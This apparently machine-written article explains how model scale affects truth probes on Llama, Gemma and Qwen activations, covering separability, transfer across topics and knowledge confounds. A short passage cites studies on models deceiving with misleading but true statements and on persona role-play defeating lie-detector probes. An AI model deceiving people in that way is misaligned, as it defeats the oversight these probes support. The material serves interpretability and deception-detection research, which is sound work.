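# How Model Scale Affects the Linear and Abstract Encoding of Truth in Language Models

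## How truth is read from a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network trained on text to predict the next word or piece of a word. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which can hold information that never reaches its output. A truth probe is a small classifier that uses some of these activations to estimate whether the sentence is true. Interest in truth probes comes mostly from the fact that models produce falsehoods fluently, and a person who cannot check an answer would like some sign of whether the model's activations mark it as false.

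People most want to use probes to check the largest models, so it matters how well probes work as models grow. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model and concluded that larger models represent truth more generally, in a way that holds across topics and sentence structures.

### From words to activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Layers do not replace this vector. Each one reads from it and adds a result back in, so after layer ℓ the vector is a plain sum:

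h(ℓ) = token's starting vector + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer ℓ

An activation here means this vector at one layer and one token position. Its length grows with the model. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) lists 4,096 numbers for the smallest Llama 3 model and 16,384 for the largest. Layers read the stream by taking weighted sums of its entries. A linear probe does the same, so whatever it finds is in a format that later layers could use.

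Each layer has a part called attention, which moves information between token positions. In the models discussed here, it moves information only forward. When a model reads "The city of Denver is in Vietnam.", the activation at "The" can't contain information about Denver, but the activation at the full stop can draw on the whole sentence. So nearly everyone who trains truth probes takes activations from the end of the statement.

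Marks and Tegmark used a technique called patching to test whether the final activation does in fact summarise the statement. They gave the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 two statements already labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada" for the model to label. They then ran the prompt again with Toronto in place of Chicago and copied activations, one position and layer at a time, from the Toronto run into the Chicago run. As expected, the model's answer shifted towards TRUE when they copied activations at the city's name and at the very end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. The answer also shifted when they copied activations at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, where a summary of the whole claim would be expected. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*,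 had found that information about a text's emotional tone similarly gathers at commas and full stops.

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was an exception, showing the pattern for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish words. The standard reading position may therefore suit the largest model of the family slightly less well than the smaller ones, which could make its probes look worse than they would at a better position.

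### The statements, and what "truth" covers

Most work on this subject uses Marks and Tegmark's datasets or extensions of them. Each dataset follows a fixed template. The facts are easy, so a probe's failure probably doesn't mean the model lacked the fact.

| Dataset | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Baghdad is in China. | False |
| Negated cities | The city of Boston is not in Australia. | True |
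| Translations | The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'. | True |
| Negated translations | The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'. | True |
| Larger than | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | False |
| Smaller than | Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-four. | True |

Two more datasets join pairs of statements about cities with "and" or "or". Marks and Tegmark also adapted older, less carefully controlled datasets, in which some statements are ambiguous. For example, one includes "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", labeled as true.

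The negated sets also help distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects only how probable the text is. For plain statements, the probability a model assigns to the text follows truth closely. Across the city statements, the correlation between truth and the probability assigned by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 is 0.85. For the negated city statements it is −0.63, because the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. A probe that had picked up only on probability would do well on the plain set and badly on its negation. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token, and those probes scored worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability diverge.

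"Truth" here means the factuality of a simple declarative sentence that the model reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) distinguish this from the correctness of the model's own answers, which a parallel literature studies. Truth also differs from honesty. A model that answers "Paris is in Egypt" because a user asked for a wrong answer has followed an instruction, but the sentence is still false. Conversely, Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, shows that some models can deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Role-play complicates the distinction further. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models adopt personas such as a conspiracy theorist, and many of the eight existing probes they tried failed on the answers.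 Finally, most people believe simple, uncontroversial facts, so datasets of such facts cannot be used to distinguish what is true from what is widely believed.

### Two linear probes

Logistic regression is the usual choice of probe. Write h for an activation and μ for the average activation in the training set. The probe estimates

P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The dot product multiplies each entry of w by the matching entry of h − μ and adds up the results, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w until the estimates match the labels as closely as possible. The trained w is the candidate truth direction.

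Mass-mean probing, which Marks and Tegmark proposed as a simpler alternative, needs no fitting. It subtracts the mean activation of the false statements, μ₋, from the mean activation of the true ones, μ₊:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋, P(true) = σ(θ · (h − μ))

A small example shows how the two can differ. Suppose activations had only two entries, and four statements gave these:

- true: (3, 1) and (1, −1)
- false: (−1, 1) and (−3, −1)

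The overall mean is (0, 0). The true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0), so θ = (4, 0). The true statements score 12 and 4 and the false ones −4 and −12, so a threshold at zero classifies all four correctly.

Logistic regression also sorts the statements correctly, but it finds a different direction. Within each class, a feature unrelated to truth spreads the points along the diagonal (1, 1). Because the classes are perfectly separable, logistic regression moves towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between them, here (1, −1), which ignores the diagonal spread. Both true statements now score 2 and both false ones −2. This separates the classes more cleanly, but changing a statement from false to true moves its activations horizontally, not along (1, −1).

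When the test statements come from the same source as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark correct the mass-mean probe by scoring each statement with θᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. The correction gives less weight to directions in which activations vary for reasons other than truth. They prove that it recovers the logistic regression direction when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, so the two probes are more closely related than the example suggests.

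### Separable and abstract

Researchers usually score a probe by AUROC, the fraction of all pairs of one true and one false statement in which the true one gets the higher score. If two true statements score 5 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and −3, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means the probe puts nearly every pair in the wrong order.

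AUROC does not depend on where the threshold is set, but a badly set threshold can lower a probe's accuracy. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested one probe on sentences that a model had written itself and got an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64%. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classified too many sentences as true. When they used a held-out portion of the sentences to set the threshold, it rose to about 0.88, and accuracy on the rest was 71%.

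The statement that a model represents truth linearly can mean two things. The first is separability, which means that some direction in the model's activations separates the true statements in a given set from the false ones. The second is abstraction, which means that a single direction does this across many topics and sentence forms. Researchers test abstraction by measuring transfer, which involves training a probe on one dataset and scoring it on another.

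A model can have the first property without the second. We can add four negated statements to the example, with the true ones at (−3, 1) and (−1, −1) and the false ones at (1, 1) and (3, −1). A mass-mean probe trained on these four has θ = (−4, 0) and separates true from false perfectly. The probe trained on the original statements has θ = (4, 0), so it scores the true negated statements −12 and −4 and the false ones 4 and 12, for an AUROC of 0. Poulis and colleagues found a similar reversal in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They trained probes on plain city statements, and the layer 8 probe was nearly perfect on such statements and nearly perfectly reversed on their negations.

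A linear probe with 4,096 adjustable weights can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred statements, and the negated translation set has only 354. Larger models have longer activations, which makes such fitting even easier. High scores on the training statements are therefore weak evidence that a model encodes truth, so probes need to be tested on statements they have not seen. As a control, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, also trained probes on the same Llama 3.1 architecture with random weights. On held-out statements about animals, these probes reached AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, against 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes' success depended on something the model had learned in training.

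### The dispute over early probes

Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained a small non-linear network on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b, an older Meta model, and 83% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. When asked directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, OPT never exceeded about 56% accuracy. The two models are almost the same size, so parameter count explains essentially none of the gap between 71% and 83%.

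Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the method on a 33-billion-parameter Llama model. The probes again did well on unseen topics, but most scored below chance on sentences containing the word "not". Contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without truth labels, did little better than guessing on similar material.

Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection would stand even if those results improved. A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, and many properties coincide with truth on a limited dataset, such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". An accurate probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe extracts. They compare the probe to a forecaster who does well by reversing the stock tips of an uncle who is reliably wrong. The forecasts depend on the uncle's advice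 but don't express his opinions.

Marks and Tegmark answered part of this by adding a probe's direction to the activations of false translation statements. They measured how far the model's answer moved towards the one it gives for true statements, where 0 is no effect and 1 is the full distance. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the mass-mean direction from city statements scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. So the models do use something along these directions, although how much the choice of probe matters seems to depend on the model. The directions may still track a property that only resembles truth, at least for common beliefs.

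Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the models. They argue that a simple probe finds a consistent truth direction when the model has one, and that weaker models often don't. If they are right, the negative results of 2023 are better evidence about that year's models than about probing. The way to test this is to compare results across models.

### What "larger" can mean

Such a comparison has to settle what it is comparing. A model can be larger in its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It can have trained on more text, which developers count in tokens. Or it can simply be more capable, scoring higher on general benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. These tend to rise together, but not reliably, as scores from Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, and from Google DeepMind's report *Gemma 2* (2024) show for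 models before any chat training:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 45.3 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 2 trillion | 54.8 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 68.9 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | 66.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 2 trillion | 52.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 71.3 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 13 trillion | 75.2 |

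The small Llama 3 nearly matches a Llama 2 about nine times its size.

Pythia, a set of models from the research group EleutherAI, offers the cleanest test of the effect of parameter count alone. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens each, with the same data in the same order. The smaller sizes now also exist in ten versions with different random starting points, which *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses. Researchers can therefore check whether a difference between two of these sizes is due to chance. However, all the Pythia models are weak by present standards. They also differ in more than parameter count, since the 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers and the 410-million-parameter model has 24.

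Truth-probe studies use Meta's Llama models most. Every size of Llama 2 trained on the same number of tokens, which makes it a fair second choice for isolating the effect of size, and the models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) extend the range to 405 billion parameters. The effect of size is much harder to isolate in Google's Gemma family. Its larger models trained on more text, and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 learned by distillation, in which a small model imitates the predictions of a bigger one, while the 27-billion version did not. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) recommends Alibaba's Qwen3 family for studying scale because it has six conventional sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. However, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), much of the small models' ability also comes from distillation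 from stronger ones.

Bao and colleagues compare eight models across generations, ordered by general capability from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Parameter count, training text and tuning all change across these models, so a trend across them doesn't show which factor is responsible.

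## How cleanly true and false separate within one topic as models grow

Within a single dataset, true and false statements usually separate more cleanly in the larger models of a family. The best measurements of this come from small models and obscure facts. It is harder to say whether parameter count causes the improvement, because larger models have also learned more of the facts that researchers test them on.

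### Llama

Marks and Tegmark began by plotting the activations of Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For the axes, they used the first two directions from principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. This method doesn't use the truth labels, so true and false statements form separate groups in the plot only if truth is one of the largest differences among the activations.

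In the 7B model, statements comparing numbers grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70B model, they separated along the same direction for both. All three models were trained on the same number of tokens, so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than most model comparisons do.

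However, a truth direction can exist but be too faint to appear in these plots, which show only the first two components. Marks and Tegmark kept the dataset's numbers between 51 and 99 because, over a wider range, differences in the size of the numbers dominated the plots. When they took activations at the last word instead of the full stop, the main components sometimes tracked the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" grouped together whether or not they were true. The 7B result therefore shows that wording outweighs truth in that model's activations. Truth may still be encoded there, since Azaria and Mitchell's probe did well on unseen topics with a Llama 2 of the same size.

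Bao and colleagues used a measure that takes the labels into account. At each layer, they divided the variance between the two classes, true and false statements, by the variance within them. Suppose that true statements score 3 and 1 along some direction and false ones score −1 and −3. The class means are 2 and −2, so the variance between classes is 4. Each statement is 1 away from its class mean, so the variance within classes is 1 and the ratio is 4.

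In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio peaked at layer 12. In Llama 2 7B, it peaked only for the Spanish translations, and the other topics showed minimal separation at any layer. The models are almost the same size, so parameter count can't explain the difference. A likelier cause is that Llama 3.1 was trained on about seven times as much text.

The flat curves for Llama 2 may also understate how well it separates true from false statements. Each curve pools plain, negated and compound statements about a topic. If negation reverses the truth direction in a model, the plain and negated statements can cancel out, so that true and false statements have the same average position. The ratio is then close to zero even if true and false statements separate perfectly within each sentence form.

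Supervised probes can detect a truth direction even when it is not prominent, and they leave less room for model size to affect accuracy. In *DePass*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic regression probe at every layer of six instruction-tuned models. Four were Llama models between 7B and 70B, and two were Qwen2 models of 1.5B and 7B. The labelled prompts came from CounterFact, a set of factual claims with false alternatives, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across the models, accuracy on held-out prompts rose with depth and often passed 90% in the middle-to-late layers, which makes it difficult to tell whether larger models separate true from false better.

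### Gemma and Qwen

The published evidence for Gemma and Qwen is less direct. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) reports as a limitation that smaller models showed weaker separation in principal component plots, especially in later layers. However, it includes such plots only for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, so readers can't compare them with plots for smaller models.

Their numerical results come from interventions on models judging statements with "Yes" or "No". They searched for directions whose removal from the activations made a correct answer switch. A single direction switched at least 98.6% of answers in each of the five models, which ranged from 2B to 14B parameters. Size mattered when they looked for several perpendicular directions that would work in any positive combination. With five such directions, random combinations switched 97.3% of answers in Gemma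 2 9B but only 27.1% in Gemma 2 2B. The corresponding figures were 100% for Qwen2.5 14B and 65.3% for Qwen2.5 3B.

The larger models have more independent directions that change the answer. This differs from separating true and false cleanly along one direction, and the small models did about as well as the large ones on the single-direction test. The search also selects for any direction that flips the output, which could include a direction for saying "yes" as well as one for truth.

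Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, provide the clearest size comparison for Gemma. Besides attention, each layer of a model contains a second part called an MLP. Its output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, which the paper calls value vectors:

MLP output = k₁v₁ + k₂v₂ + … + kₙvₙ

Training fixes the value vectors v, while their weights k depend on the text. Liu and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with each candidate answer in turn and recorded the weights at the last token. For most value vectors, the weight was unrelated to which answer was right. A small minority consistently had their highest weight on the right answer, and others consistently had their lowest weight on it. The method, TruthV, uses 30 labelled examples to pick the most accurate 0.1% of value vectors and then combines their votes.

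The table gives average accuracy over ten datasets for the vectors that peak on right answers. The middle column shows a baseline that chooses the answer the model assigns the highest probability.

| Model | Most probable answer | TruthV |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.1% | 78.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 41.7% | 66.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 44.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.6% | 58.0% |
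| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 41.0% | 70.3% |

TruthV's accuracy rises with size in each model family tested at two sizes, and it rises more than the baseline's. From Gemma 2 2B to 9B, TruthV gains 8 points and the baseline gains 3. Across families, size predicts very little about accuracy. For example, Gemma 2 2B does as well as Llama 2 Chat 13B.

Model size doesn't explain all of the gains within families. Gemma 2 9B was also trained on four times as much text as the 2B model. Llama 3.2 3B scored low partly because it was hard to find the right vectors from 30 examples. When Liu and colleagues selected the vectors using the full training set of a science-question dataset, the model's accuracy on that dataset rose from 50% to 72%, slightly above the 8B model's accuracy with 30 examples.

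TruthV also measures something weaker than linear separation. On a dataset about everyday physics, the best value vector usually had a higher weight for the right answer than for the wrong one. But the typical weight varied so much between questions that, once pooled, the weights for right and wrong answers overlapped too heavily for any single threshold to separate them. The result shows that larger models make it easier to compare two answers to the same question, but a truth probe has to judge a statement in isolation.

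### Knowledge and size

A model cannot represent a statement as false if it has no information about it. Larger models have learned more facts, so they should separate true from false better on any fixed list of facts, even if they represent the facts they have learned exactly as smaller models do. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) measured both factual knowledge and the separation of true from false in 14 small models.

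The test used 250 pairs of true and false statements from CounterFact, which contains many obscure facts, such as that Olaus Rudbeck spoke Swedish. To estimate how much each model knew, Vicidomini had it complete 200 CounterFact prompts, always taking the most probable next token. The know-rate is the share of prompts for which the right answer appeared within eight tokens.

Vicidomini then compared two ways of reading truth from the activations. One uses the single direction along which the true and false members of a pair tend to differ most. The other uses a logistic regression probe trained on the full activation. The scores below are AUROCs on held-out pairs.

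| Model | Know-rate | Single axis | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 32% | 0.790 | 0.848 | 0.058 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 3B | 40% | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 |
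| Granite 1B | 26% | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 |
| Granite 3B | 34% | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.098 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 |

In Qwen, Llama and IBM's Granite, both scores rise with each increase in model size. Some of these gains are small compared with the sampling error of about 0.022 per score, but the gain from Qwen2.5 0.5B to 1.5B is well above it. The know-rate also rises with each increase in size, so it is almost impossible to separate the effects of size and knowledge using these rows.

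Qwen2.5 Coder 3B, a version specialised for programming, helps distinguish the effect of parameter count from that of knowledge. It has twice as many parameters as Qwen2.5 1.5B but the same know-rate, and the two models' scores are practically identical. This result would be expected if knowledge drives separation and parameter count matters only by adding knowledge. However, this is only one case, and specialised training may have changed more than the know-rate.

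Comparisons at a fixed size also suggest that training matters a lot. Among models of about 1B parameters, the full probe scored 0.831 on both Llama 3.2 and TinyLlama but only 0.644 on OLMo 2. Llama 3.2 1B was trained partly by distillation from a larger model and TinyLlama was not, so distillation made no visible difference here. OLMo's score is an average, and its results varied widely by kind of fact. CounterFact covers more than 30 kinds, such as native languages and manufacturers, and OLMo's single axis exceeded an AUROC of 0.6 on only 13 of the 33 tested, compared with 27 for Gemma 2 2B.

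The know-rate is itself a rough measure. If *k* is the share of facts a model knows, we can ask how well a probe could do by sorting those facts perfectly and guessing on the rest. At best, it would put a true and a false statement in the right order every time, except when both concerned unknown facts, where it would be right half the time:

AUROC = 1 − ½(1 − k)²

With *k* at 0.32, this gives 0.77, but the full probe on Qwen2.5 1.5B reached 0.854. Either the model contains information about facts it fails to produce, or the probe benefits from something other than truth, such as how plausible an answer sounds. The first probably explains at least part of the gap, since a model can encode a fact and still continue the sentence differently. Tokenisers and completion styles also differ between families, so Vicidomini compares know-rates only within a family.

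Vicidomini also claims that the gap between the axis and the probe widens as knowledge falls. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the gap was 0.051 on 45 pairs of common facts (0.938 against 0.989), 0.062 on CounterFact, and 0.203 on a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA (0.638 against 0.841). The first two gaps are too similar to be much evidence for this claim. The larger gap on the mixture seems to come from using one axis for very different kinds of material.

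The claim that the gap shrinks as the know-rate rises also does poorly within model families. The gap grows slightly from Qwen2.5 0.5B to 1.5B and from Granite 1B to 3B, and the instruction-tuned Gemma has a far smaller gap than the original despite a lower know-rate. Vicidomini takes a wide gap to mean that truth is spread over more dimensions, but this is doubtful because a logistic regression probe also uses a single direction. The gap measures how far the most prominent difference between true and false statements falls short of the direction that best separates them.

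The truth signal does seem to become more prominent with size. At each model's best layer, Vicidomini also fitted an axis to the attention output alone, before it joins the rest of the residual stream. This axis always beat the one fitted to the full stream, which suggests that other content partly obscures the truth signal. The advantage fell from 0.085 to 0.053 to 0.039 across the three Qwen sizes, and also fell with size in Llama and Granite. This fits the Llama 2 plots, in which surface wording was more prominent than truth only in the smallest model.

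None of the studies above used Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same text. Larger Pythia models would still learn more from that text, so a test that isolates the effect of size would need to compare the models on facts that all of them know.

### Ruling out artefacts

A larger model gives a probe more numbers to fit and more layers to choose from, and either could produce a spurious trend. Bao and colleagues ease the first concern by showing that probes did little better than guessing on a model with random weights. But this control covers only one architecture and one dataset. Only the mass-mean probe scored noticeably above chance, and the control does not show whether that excess would grow in a wider model. Probes scored perfectly on the trained model, so this dataset is too easy to reveal any advantage a larger model might have.

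Choosing the best layer inflates scores more seriously. Vicidomini shuffled the true and false labels within the 45 pairs of common facts and reran the whole analysis, including the search over layers. Even with meaningless labels, the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.588, and it exceeded 0.664 in one shuffle in twenty. Deeper models offer more chances to find a high score by luck, and Qwen2.5 3B has 36 layers while the 0.5B version has 24. The problem shrinks with larger test sets, and it is unlikely to explain differences as large as those between the smallest Qwen models.

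Fixing the layer in advance would not solve this, because the best layer differs between model sizes. It was layer 13 of 24 in Qwen2.5 0.5B and layer 17 of 36 in the 3B model. For Llama 3.1, Bao and colleagues used layer 12 at 8B and layer 33 at 70B.

Leaving out the full stop can inflate a probe's score. The last token of a statement is then the answer itself, so the probe can learn which words tend to be right answers. Without full stops, Vicidomini got an average AUROC of 0.534 before the first layer. Adding them brought the score to exactly 0.5, or chance, because every statement then ended in the same token.

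### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe trained only on true and false statements has no category for claims the model has learned nothing about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) added one in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They tested 16 models of roughly 3B to 14B parameters from the Gemma, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements contain invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," so no model can have learned whether they are true.

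One study let ordinary true/false probes abstain. It used conformal prediction, with a separate set of labelled examples, to determine which labels were credible for each statement, and counted a statement as "neither" unless exactly one label was credible. The probes still often confidently classified statements about invented cities and medicines as true or false. Linear probes trained on all three classes (true, false and neither) did substantially better. The best of them also used every token in a statement, whereas the ordinary probes were trained only on the last one.

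Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the direction for "true" was not the opposite of the direction for "false". They conclude that truth does not lie on a single axis. But their method could give this result even if truth did lie on a single axis. Suppose that the first entry of an activation encodes truth and the second encodes whether the names are familiar, with true statements at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and invented ones at (0, −1). The true statements differ from the average of the other two classes by (1.5, 1), and the false ones by (−1.5, 1). These directions are far from opposite because both also point away from the unfamiliar names, yet the first entry alone perfectly separates the true statements from the false ones.

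The "neither" class suggests one way knowledge could produce the trend across model sizes. A small model may represent an obscure but real city much as it represents an invented one. As models grow, more statements in a fixed dataset would move from the "neither" group into the true and false groups. The measured separation would then improve even if models of every size represented known facts the same way. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's main results average over all 16 models, so they do not show whether this happens.

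## Whether one truth direction works across topics

A direction that separates true statements about cities from false ones may be useless for statements about Spanish words. In the Llama 2 models, transfer between datasets improves on average as the models grow, but the results for individual pairs of datasets are much less consistent, and transfer gets much worse for one pair.

### The transfer experiment

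Marks and Tegmark trained each probe on 80% of a dataset, using activations at the full stop ending each statement. They then tested it, without further training, on the remaining 20% and on every other dataset in full. Each training set contained city statements alone, city statements with their negations, "larger than" statements alone, or "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together. The eleven test sets included the simple templates, compound statements, and the older, messier datasets.

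They repeated this with logistic regression and mass-mean probes on the 7B, 13B and 70B models. Where the training data came in opposite pairs, they also used contrast-consistent search, which doesn't need truth labels. For comparison, they trained another probe directly on each test set to estimate how well a linear probe could do there.

Probes generalised better in the larger models. In the most striking case, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translation statements correctly in both the 13B and 70B models, even though the two topics have almost nothing in common.

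Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, lists four of the mass-mean accuracies for these two models. Guessing would give about 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than and smaller than | Translations | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.75 | 0.37 |

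In the first two rows, the 13B model is already close to perfect, so a larger model can improve the scores only slightly. The gain from 0.96 to 0.99 amounts to about ten of the 354 statements. Wording can't explain these scores, since a classifier that Garg trained on the text alone got 0.49 and 0.50.

In the last two rows, where the probe was trained on only one sentence form, accuracy changes a lot as model size increases, but in opposite directions. A probe trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" goes from getting almost every statement wrong to doing slightly better than guessing. A probe trained on cities and tested on negated cities goes from fairly good to worse than guessing. So probes transfer better in larger models on average, but not for every pair.

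The 0.55 does not necessarily contradict the plots of the 70B model, in which "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along the same direction, because those plots used both datasets and this probe was trained on only one. A poor threshold may also have lowered the accuracy. Marks and Tegmark found that many of their training sets did not determine a good threshold, so a probe may rank statements better than its accuracy suggests.

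The type of probe also affects accuracy. In an earlier version of the experiment, on the original 13B Llama, probes trained on cities and negated cities averaged 73% across the test sets with logistic regression, 84% with contrast-consistent search and 86% with mass-mean probing. That is a 13-point spread within a single model, so a comparison of model sizes should always include the type of probe used.

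### Why knowing more is not enough

Larger models encode more facts, so they separate true from false statements better within a dataset. But this does not mean the same direction will work on another dataset, as the number comparisons show.

"Sixty-one is larger than fifty-two" is true because its first number is bigger, which would make a "smaller than" statement false. Suppose a model encodes two features along perpendicular directions: whether the statement is true, and whether its first number is bigger. In the "larger than" dataset the two features always coincide, so the direction of a mass-mean probe combines both. If truth shifts the activations by a distance *a* and number order shifts them by *b*, the probe's direction is (a, b).

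In the "smaller than" dataset, true statements differ from false ones by (a, −b). The average difference in the probe's score is therefore

(a, b) · (a, −b) = a² − b²

The probe works if truth is the more prominent feature, but its predictions are reversed if number order is more prominent. If a larger model encoded both features twice as strongly, the same feature would still be more prominent, so a reversed probe would stay reversed. Transfer improves only if truth becomes stronger relative to number order.

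Marks and Tegmark propose this kind of explanation for models of intermediate size. For city statements, their example of a competing feature is close association, such as that between "Beijing" and "China". On this view, scale makes truth more prominent relative to features that coincide with it on only some datasets.

Gaps in what the models learned also can't explain the low accuracies in the table. A model that hadn't learned which of two numbers was larger would give a probe an accuracy near 0.5. An accuracy of 0.07 means that the probe consistently reversed true and false, mislabeling 93% of the statements. Nor is it plausible that the probe's accuracy on negated cities was 0.37 for the 70B model because that model had learned less geography than the 13B model.

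Knowledge probably contributes to the average, because some of the older test sets contain obscure facts. Suppose a probe trained directly on such a dataset gets 70% in a small model and 85% in a large one, while a probe transferred from another topic gets 65% and 80%. Transfer accuracy is 15 points higher in the large model, but the transferred probe is 5 points less accurate than the direct one in both models. This gap is the best measure of abstraction, and calculating it requires probes trained directly on each test set.

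Differences caused by the choice of layer can also be mistaken for effects of model size. In the 8B Llama 3.1, the reversal on negated statements that Poulis and colleagues found at layer 8 appeared from layer 4 to layer 10 and disappeared in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression in the 13B Llama 2, so a larger model could seem more abstract partly because its activations came from a layer further along in this progression. Testing every layer at every size would separate the two effects.

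### Truth or probable text

A probe trained on statements about cities could also transfer to statements about translations by detecting probable text rather than truth. The probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on likely and unlikely text help to test this. Each of the 10,000 non-factual training passages ended in either the most probable or the 100th most probable next token, according to the original 13B Llama.

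Probes trained on text probability generally did poorly, though they did clearly better than chance on plain city statements. They failed on negated statements and did especially badly on number comparisons, where probability is nearly unrelated to truth. Probes trained on true and false statements did better, so they must have found more than a general signal for probable text.

The control has two weaknesses. Its passages can be up to 100 tokens long and can stop mid-sentence, so a probe trained on them might do badly on short factual statements simply because the format differs. The control also tests only a general signal for probability, so a narrower feature, such as the association between a city and its country, could still explain some of the transfer.

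The transfer from number comparisons to Spanish is arguably better evidence. Truth and probability are nearly unrelated in the number datasets, so a probe trained on them can learn little about probability. It still classified the translations almost perfectly in both larger models.

### Whether the model uses the direction

To test whether models use a probe's direction, Marks and Tegmark added it to the activations of statements about Spanish translations. Each prompt gave several statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabelled one such as "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'floor'." They added the direction at the end of the unlabelled statement.

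Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over a set of statements. The normalised indirect effect for false statements is

NIE = (D after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An NIE of 1 means the model treats false statements as it normally treats true ones. In the original 13B Llama, for example, D was −0.45 for false statements and 0.55 for true ones. Adding the mass-mean direction from city statements raised D for the false statements to 0.25, for an NIE of (0.25 + 0.45) / (0.55 + 0.45) = 0.70. For true statements, the researchers subtract the direction and define the NIE the same way.

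For Llama 2, the effect of size depends on the probe. Between 13B and 70B, the score for the logistic regression direction from cities rose from 0.13 to 0.55 on false statements and from 0.19 to 0.99 on true statements. The score for the mass-mean direction fell from 0.77 to 0.58 on false statements.

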